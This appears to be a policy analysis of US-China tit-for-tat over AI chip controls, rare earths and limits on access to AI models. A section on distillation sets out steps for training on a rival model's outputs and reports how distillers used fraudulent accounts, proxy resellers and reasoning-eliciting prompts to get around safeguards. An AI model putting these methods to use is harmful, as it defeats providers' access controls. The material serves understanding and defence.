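It is hard to tell what prompted these licences. They came nine months after the American rule, but only three days after the Netherlands published limits on exports of its lithography machines and three days before Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, arrived in Beijing. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called them just the start of China's countermeasures. The ministry said the licences targeted no country, and they applied to buyers everywhere.

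### Replies within days

BIS widened its chip rules on 17 October 2023. The summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the changes as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules. Three days after the changes, China announced that exporters would need licences for high-grade graphite, the main material in battery anodes, from 1 December. A ministry could hardly have drafted that order in three days, and it revised temporary graphite controls that China had run since 2006. Beijing may therefore have timed the order as a reply to the US rules without having designed it as one.

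In December 2024 the delay fell to one day. On Monday 2 December BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tool and blacklisted 140 companies, and on Tuesday China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamonds, to the United States. Reason calls the ban a direct response, and in this case the evidence is strong. China's earlier licensing rules for the same metals, including those for antimony in August 2024, had covered exports to every country, while the December order named only the United States. It also barred companies in other countries from passing Chinese supplies on to American buyers, much as US rules restrict the transfer of American technology between other countries.

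Even so, Beijing had prepared the legal basis for the ban. New regulations on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, had taken effect two days earlier, on 1 December.

Much of the antimony still reached the United States. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the country imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined, according to customs data that Reuters examined. Exporters evade mineral bans much as smugglers evade chip controls, by shipping through a third country.

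On 9 December 2024, China's market regulator opened an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. Beijing had approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but US export controls had since made it impossible for Nvidia to meet that condition in full. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid.

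### Rare earths, tariffs and the truce at Busan

China's most damaging measure was a response to a tariff, not a chip control. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced an extra 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced a 34 per cent tariff on American goods and began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents these licences as retaliation for the American limits on chips, but the timing suggests they were a response to the tariff.

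The tariff exchange that followed resembled the popular picture of 1930 more closely than anything else in this record. Over nine days each government answered the other's tariffs with its own, as the 1930 model predicts, and by 11 April the new American tariffs on China had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. At Geneva on 12 May each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. China kept its rare-earth licensing requirements, and the dispute over them ended only with the June truce, which followed American limits on chip-design software and ethane.

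On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. On 9 October China announced that, from December, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. This rule closely resembled the American rules on foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing said it would decide case by case on rare earths meant for making the most advanced chips. It also added five rare earths to its licence list and introduced controls on some battery materials.

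Trump responded on 10 October by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, before either threat took effect, and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States cut its fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 per cent, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the subsidiaries rule. China suspended the October rules and, from November, the metals ban of December 2024. According to the White House, China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including the Nvidia inquiry and the anti-dumping case of September 2025, which might have led to Chinese duties on American chips.

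After the Busan meeting, the United States kept its bans on the best chips and tools, and China kept its April 2025 licence requirements and its ban on dual-use exports to the American military.

### Turning down Nvidia's chips

Washington has twice loosened its limits on AI chips, and both times Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips that became available. The first was the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. The United States stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

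The second loosening concerned the stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Press reports that month said that Chinese customs officers were turning the chips away and that, two weeks later, Chinese officials approved purchases by a few large companies. At the end of February, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

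Beijing's reluctance to buy the H20 makes little sense as a reprisal, because it followed an easing of US controls. The obvious alternative explanation is substitution, since every H20 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, does not get. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, gave Beijing a further reason in July 2025 when he said that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Bargaining also plays some part, since a buyer that can do without the H20 can hold out for something better, and Beijing's reluctance came before the United States offered the H200.

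Beijing discouraged imports of weaker American chips, but Chinese companies rented stronger ones in data centres abroad.

### From the May guidance to the August countermeasures

On 31 May 2026 BIS told exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to the overseas units of Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to 17 November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations in January 2025, and when BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. The guidance states that it had not, and allows data centres to keep using chips they already had.

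China responded only verbally to Washington's latest AI chip guidance. On 4 June a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and urged it to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Lawyers Liu consulted for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. The lack of a reprisal is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because there was little new to retaliate against.

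On 8 June the Pentagon lengthened its list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military, and on 22 June China put ten American firms on its export control list. Eight were mostly defence companies, and the other two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to rebuild an American supply of magnets. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the effect on Chinese magnet exports as largely symbolic but expects higher costs and delays for the American projects. If so, the measure was shrewder than it looked, because Beijing targeted companies that could loosen its hold over rare earths.

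The August exchange was larger and also did not directly concern AI chips. Over the previous months the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, home routers and undersea cables, and then advanced robots and power inverters. On 31 July, a day after the two governments' trade negotiators held a video call, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a list of those it links to forced labour.

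China's reply of 5 August followed the American measures quite closely. It suspended inspections by American certification bodies, put an American compliance-testing company on a countermeasure list and listed six American entities for supporting the sanctions over Xinjiang, the region the forced-labour list concerns. It also opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers and, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States with immediate effect. The ministry called the package "generally restrained" and promised further measures if Washington continued, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

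China answered US blacklists and measures against laboratories with its own, which supports the idea that it replies in kind when it has something similar to withhold. It buys few American drones, so instead of copying the US limit on drone imports, it restricted parts that American drone makers need.

### November 2026

In early November 2026, both sides renewed the truce, which Trump and Xi had agreed to extend by two months at their Washington summit in September. Beijing welcomed the extension, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). On the American side, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the subsidiaries rule on hold from 9 November until 10 January 2027. A new US–China Board of Trade met for the first time, by video, on 13 November.

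The remote-access rule came from a dispute within the United States. In the week before it, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The announcement from BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

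The rule went on public display on Monday 16 November, and Trump left for Asia the same day. The new limit applies to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and

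12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

A Chinese company could therefore still rent a few hundred such chips from an operator with no other Chinese customers, but not the tens of thousands that companies use to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, or by 17 February 2027, to keep their Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

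Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If that is right, fear of a Chinese reaction delayed an American chip control for some time, until a scandal overcame that fear. But Trump was explaining away a dispute between two of his own cabinet secretaries, which gave him a motive to offer this explanation.

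Beijing responded on Tuesday 17 November, when the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" and objected to "long-arm jurisdiction" (American rules that bind companies in third countries), Xinhua reported. The commerce ministry made its conditional threat of countermeasures the same day, Global Times reported. Two days later the rule took effect, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Trump asked Xi to do more for American farmers. Ng quotes a consultant at the summit who thought farm trade was easier to advance than chips.

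On 24 November, eight days after the rule appeared, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the December 2024 metals ban. The extension moved the end date from 27 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute attached to the ministry, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force.

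The extension is better evidence of restraint than the silence after the May guidance, since the November rule did take something valuable from Chinese companies. But the two months match the extension the leaders agreed to in September, so Beijing may only have been keeping a promise it made before the rule existed. The new date also falls 17 days after the truce runs out, which gives Beijing time to see whether the talks succeed and bring the ban back if they fail.

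In the latest exchange, on 30 November, three American agencies warned companies in an advisory about laws China had introduced during the year. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the laws targeted no country and were "defensive in nature", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The ministry complained again about export controls but announced no countermeasure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

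### Whether the replies grew and what they won

China's responses to US chip controls grew until October 2025, from a legal complaint to limits on one company, then licences for a few materials, a ban aimed at one country, and finally rules that claimed authority over manufacturers throughout the world. In 2026 its responses became smaller. Beijing protested against the May guidance, kept its June and August measures narrow and, as of 1 December, had answered the remote-access rule only with a threat. The escalation has therefore not been one-way, although the truce gives both governments a reason to hold off that could disappear in January.

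It is also imprecise to say that China's measures grew, because they covered different goods. The December 2024 ban was formally the harshest step up to then, but its likely cost was small. The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cut American output by about $3.4 billion a year, or roughly 0.01 per cent. The April 2025 licence requirements were formally milder, because exporters could still apply for permission, but the requirements did far more harm.

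Washington kept tightening its chip rules and hardly retreated until it faced China's rare-earth measures. In 2025 it withdrew its recently imposed limits on chip-design software and ethane in exchange for rare earths, then suspended the subsidiaries rule within six weeks of issuing it.

The H20 is the only case in which Washington may have eased an older limit on AI chips partly in return for Chinese concessions. Lutnick told Reuters in July 2025 that the government had put the resumption of sales "in the trade deal with the magnets". But officials also defended the decision as a way of keeping China dependent on American chips, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. China's magnet licensing probably contributed to the decision but doesn't fully explain it. The easing on the H200 is even harder to attribute to Chinese pressure, because it came while the truce was holding and Washington wanted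 a quarter of the proceeds.

The truce did not prevent the remote-access rule. American officials may still have been worried about rare earths, since they left the subsidiaries rule suspended in the same month. Treasury and White House officials may have judged that Beijing would not give up the truce over rented chips, and by early December it had not.

### Reprisal or plan

China's mineral controls, like Italy's car duties in 1930, are hard to interpret because a measure can be both a reply and planned in advance. The speed of China's replies suggests they were both. Ten days was enough time to decide to publish the October 2025 rules, but not to write several detailed orders on mining, magnets, batteries and foreign factories.

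One useful check is whether Beijing offered to drop a measure when Washington dropped its own:

- It suspended the December 2024 metals ban and the October 2025 rules as part of the truce, which marks them as reprisals or bargaining tools, however long officials had been preparing them.
- It kept the licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony that apply to all buyers. Those look more like policy, even if the choice of date was a reply.
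- The April 2025 licences have elements of both. They came two days after a tariff, but they covered every country and outlived the tariff truce.

Chinese officials describe their export controls as a permanent system. In June 2026, two days after the controls on ten American firms, the commerce ministry announced rewards for people who report illegal mineral exports and called this a normal measure, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). Experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) saw a broad shift towards closer oversight of the whole supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market calls even the June blacklisting a long-planned institutional response. These sources are state media and a Chinese market-data company, which have some interest in presenting reprisals as routine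 administration.

Their account is still partly right. China wants to keep its rare earths from foreign weapons makers, and it would probably have built some licensing system even if the United States had never restricted chips. But it might well have done so later, and it would have had less reason to aim the system at the United States. Zhou makes the official claim that China's controls mainly serve its own security and development, yet he also describes suspending them as goodwill. A government that thought the metals ban essential to its security would not suspend it two months at a time. The same objection applies to the American rule on subsidiaries, which BIS issued on national security grounds and then suspended for a truce.

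Of China's responses, only the December 2024 ban may be as clear a reprisal as Canada's duties of May 1930.

### What each side has lost

American chip companies have suffered the most visible losses on the US side, and their own government caused much of them. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 because it could no longer sell the H20s it had made or ordered. That is more than the fall in national output that the Geological Survey estimated for a complete gallium and germanium ban, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

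China's restrictions on rare-earth exports hurt a wider range of industries. Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower in May 2025 than a year before, and exports to the United States were more than 90 per cent lower. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week for lack of magnets, and Ganglani notes that the shortages threatened factories in Europe as well. The restrictions also hurt Chinese magnet makers, which lost those export sales.

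China's largest loss is in computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates put Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China in 2024 at about a million. Kessler had reason to give a low figure for Huawei, since it made his controls look effective, but later estimates such as Rhodium Group's also show a wide American lead.

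Chinese chips have improved despite the controls. In August 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in a Chinese factory on older lithography machines. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that joins 384 of its AI chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used nearly four times the electricity. Joining more chips is a reasonable answer for a country with plenty of power and a shortage of good chips, but it takes more chips, and Huawei's output was already the bottleneck. That helps explain why Chinese companies were still renting American processors in Malaysia when the November rule came into force.

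## How limits on access to AI models have been answered

Chinese developers who are short of chips can save computing power by training their models on the answers of American ones. American companies have tried to stop this since 2024, and the US government joined them in 2026. Private companies set most of these limits, so they are an awkward test of the 1930 pattern, in which one government acts and others reply.

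### Who sets the limits

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the first large cut in access. From 9 July 2024 it blocked traffic from unsupported countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). The block applied to its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers. It did not affect ordinary Chinese users, because their government had long banned ChatGPT. Developers had been using the API to get around that ban, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

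Blocking by location is easy to get around, and Chinese developers with servers abroad reported no immediate effect. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a stricter test based on ownership. Its announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, barred any firm more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to train competing models.

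Less than four weeks later, BIS applied almost the same ownership test to its own blacklist. Beijing answered the BIS rule with worldwide controls on rare earths but took no comparable step over Anthropic's policy. The comparison is imperfect because the BIS rule covered a wide range of goods, while Anthropic was withholding one service that it already did not sell in China. Beijing also had less to gain from retaliating against Anthropic, because it could bargain with Washington over a rule but had almost no leverage over a company that did no business in China.

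The first known American export control on a particular AI model came on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were off limits to everyone abroad and to foreigners inside the United States (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that officials were worried about a way of bypassing the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Instead of trying to sort customers by nationality, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the control on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

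Beijing had little reason to respond to that control, which lasted 18 days and restricted America's allies as much as China. Chinese companies also had no authorised access to lose. Beijing had even less reason to respond to the January 2025 rule on model weights, which was not enforced.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A company that wants to copy some of a rival's abilities would go through roughly these steps:

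1. It picks an ability, such as fixing faults in software, and writes thousands of requests that exercise it.
2. It sends the requests to the stronger model and saves the answers, with as much of the step-by-step reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run.
4. It trains its own model to give the saved answers to the same requests.
5. It tests the new model, finds where it still fails and goes back for more answers.

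The stronger model can also grade answers the weaker model writes, and the weaker model is then trained to write answers that score well. Either way, the copier saves money because its rival has already paid to work out how to solve the hard problems.

The most detailed public account of unauthorised distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill.

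According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data for reasoning. Proxy services resold access to Claude, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the distillers' traffic with that of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

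### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI repeated these accusations on behalf of the US government and extended them to more companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about this, and they called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

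The advisory has no legal force. The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers may work better than blocking, because a distiller can replace a blocked account but may not notice that it is training on slightly worse answers. The agencies acknowledge that Chinese companies already run quality checks to catch this, and American companies also risk giving poor answers to honest customers.

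In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Global Times, 2026), Chen and Li objected that the agencies provided no evidence. Some of the dates in the advisory are also wrong or at least confused. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The listed models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but in that case the stated period ends too early.

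The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is harder to check. DeepSeek reported training the original V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny fraction. But developers tend to use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference. Anthropic explained its evidence more fully than the agencies did, though it competes with the companies it accused and has long argued for strict export controls.

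### Sanctions on Chinese developers

By early December 2026 Washington had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer for distillation. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. In June the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

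Some Chinese developers face American restrictions for other reasons:

- The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military.
- The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, as reported by Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*.
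- On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed. The ground was the risk that they would divert AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

China did retaliate for the Pentagon list. At a press conference on 25 June, the Chinese commerce ministry openly linked its measures against American firms that month to the listing of Chinese ones (MOFCOM, 2026). It is therefore reasonable to expect a reprisal if Washington blacklists a leading developer such as DeepSeek. Washington's decision to hold off on such a listing suggests that American officials expected one too. In 1930, by contrast, Congress passed the tariff despite protests from more than twenty governments.

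### Why Beijing has little to withhold in return

Beijing could answer in kind either by keeping American models out of China or by withholding Chinese models from Americans. Keeping American models out would change little, since China has already blocked ChatGPT and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells there. Canada could retaliate by tripling its egg duty in 1930 only because Americans were still selling it eggs.

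Keeping Chinese models from Americans would be difficult because many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. An official at China's industry ministry put global downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download counts usually include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of users is far smaller, but copies are widespread.

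Beijing could still stop future releases and let the existing copies grow out of date. This would hurt some Americans. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. But the American companies that restrict access to their own models would face less low-priced competition. Similarly, American AI companies would hardly be affected if China stopped selling older chips.

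A state also cannot easily put pressure on a foreign company that sells nothing in its territory. In the minerals game, blocking minerals can work because it hurts the country that imposed the limit. A carmaker without magnets can lobby Washington to change a rule, but Anthropic's limits are in terms of service that Washington did not write. Beijing could punish other American firms in the hope that the US government would press Anthropic to change its terms, but this is a very indirect way to get a service that was never openly on sale in China.

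### Discounts, warnings and free models

The response to OpenAI's cut-off in 2024 was mostly commercial. Alibaba and nearly ten other Chinese developers quickly offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models, several at a discount, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. In the state-run China Daily, Zhang (2024), in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, acknowledged that some start-ups would suffer but thought the block might push them to innovate. A year later, Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) linked the growth of Alibaba's and Baidu's models to the absence of American ones. This substitution resembles the protection a tariff gives domestic producers, except that the protection came from foreign companies and China's own censors.

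The Chinese government became involved in the summer of 2026. On 27 July, after reports that American officials were considering sanctions over distillation, the commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Eleven days earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model that American officials accused it of building with distilled data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and observed that the ministry both denied the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries. These positions are in tension, though the ministry could mean that everyone distils and that Chinese progress doesn't depend on it.

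The day after the American advisory, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li reported. Both warnings depended on sanctions that have not come, so it is impossible to say whether Beijing would have carried them out. There is also no good evidence that the warnings prevented sanctions. Washington had held back the DeepSeek listing in June, before either warning, so the trade truce and the threat to rare-earth supplies probably mattered more.

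Meanwhile, Chinese organisations continued to distil American models. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 17 November 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on American models' output. The documents are good evidence of intent, since the organisations were describing their own work, but they do not show how much the organisations' models improved.

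Distillation is a form of evasion, much like chip smuggling, rather than retaliation. American agencies say it began no later than 2024, so it cannot be a reply to the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic argues that distillation helps Chinese companies catch up despite the chip controls, but that doing it on a large scale still requires advanced chips.

Alibaba and DeepSeek were already publishing open-weight models in 2023, before OpenAI closed its API to China, so they did not adopt the practice as a reprisal. But American limits may have made it more attractive. A company with too few chips to serve millions of foreign users can let them run its models on their own chips, and those users do not have to send their data to China.

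The strategy has won users. Chen and Li report that in early September 2026, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for the nineteenth week running on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its figures are volatile. Use of the top model, from the Chinese company Tencent, rose by 379 per cent in a single week. Even so, Chinese developers have taken some business from American ones by giving away access while American companies restricted it, a reply that the 1930 model gives no reason to expect.

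### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that could change this policy of openness. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of export controls, banning companies from exporting 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The AI items include tools for writing malicious code and finding software vulnerabilities. The table lists the main AI provisions, drawn from Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026).

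| Treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; AI agents for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Restricted | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities; designs for some advanced AI chips and memory chips; some information-processing and voice-recognition technology |
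| May qualify for easier treatment, such as automatic licences | Open-source AI; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; chips made abroad; joint research |
| Outside the controls | Online access through an API, app or website; small models that run on a user's device; technology already public |

An American who uses a Chinese model online would therefore notice no change. A foreign company might need Beijing's permission to have a Chinese developer install a very large model on the company's computers. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, as Chan notes, but the exemption for public technology should protect anything that developers have already published. The treatment of future open releases above the threshold is less certain. The ministry has said that open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences, but the state could later refuse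 to issue them.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way, with the commerce ministry. An earlier revision took a year, from a draft in December 2022 to a final text in December 2023.

The draft could be the reply in kind that has otherwise been missing, because it uses the same type of tool as the American controls. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft could be seen as a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. Cui Fan, the Beijing trade scholar, told Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue would help stop them from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

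There is also a precedent from August 2020, when President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Three weeks later, China's commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the app's most valuable component.

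The evidence for 2026 is much weaker. The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country, and Beijing had obvious reasons of its own for it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials began discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models in June, and that one option was to keep the most capable future models in China. The United States imposed its control on Fable 5 and lengthened the Pentagon list that same month, but Chinese models were also becoming worth protecting. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that people involved in the talks said the aim was to stop the West from acquiring advanced technology and promising start-ups.

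The draft's contents also count against calling it a reprisal. It applies to buyers in every country, covers solar cells and gene therapy as well as AI, and exempts the online services that Americans use most. Beijing has not offered to withdraw it if Washington eases its own limits. Chinese companies had reportedly warned that controls would slow innovation and lose them customers abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, and the exemptions look like an attempt to meet those objections.

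Beijing could still use the AI catalogue as a weapon. It first required licences for gallium and germanium exports, then banned sales of both metals to the United States. A finished catalogue would give it a similar way to control AI models.

### What the limits have cost Chinese developers

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the person thought new American limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027.

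Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans said the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. This forecast is about the remote-access rule, not distillation, though the article discusses the two together.

The evidence is thin for both companies. All the sources are anonymous, and only one linked the Z.AI delay to safeguards. Developers miss release dates for many reasons, and safeguards are a convenient excuse. Three days before the article appeared, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the company has found a way to make up for part of the delay. But this is the company's own claim, and it had reason to reassure customers.

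The safeguards could be working even though Reuters found that distillation was becoming more widespread, because developers may be putting more effort into it as each attempt yields less. Better evidence that the safeguards work would be a sustained slowdown among several of the companies named in the advisory, compared with Chinese developers that rely less on distillation. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

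Moonshot's forecast is easier to test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, at its usual pace, would release its next major model in about January 2027, while the forecast implies July 2027 or later. But the forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which goes further than the American rule. A January release would also come before the rule's February deadline for existing data centres, so it would provide little evidence of the rule's effect.

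## How countries other than the main target have responded

Every reprisal over AI described so far came from China. The 1930 tariff hit nearly all of America's trading partners, and Mann lists eleven of them as retaliators. American AI restrictions have mostly targeted China and a few other states, while Washington has asked the rest to cooperate. The claim that many states join in retaliating therefore depends on what those other governments did.

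### The Netherlands and Japan

In January 2023, under pressure from Washington, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to adopt their own limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese chip factories can't easily replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms sell equipment that coats, etches and cleans silicon wafers. The American controls of October 2022 would have achieved much less if Chinese buyers could have switched to these suppliers.

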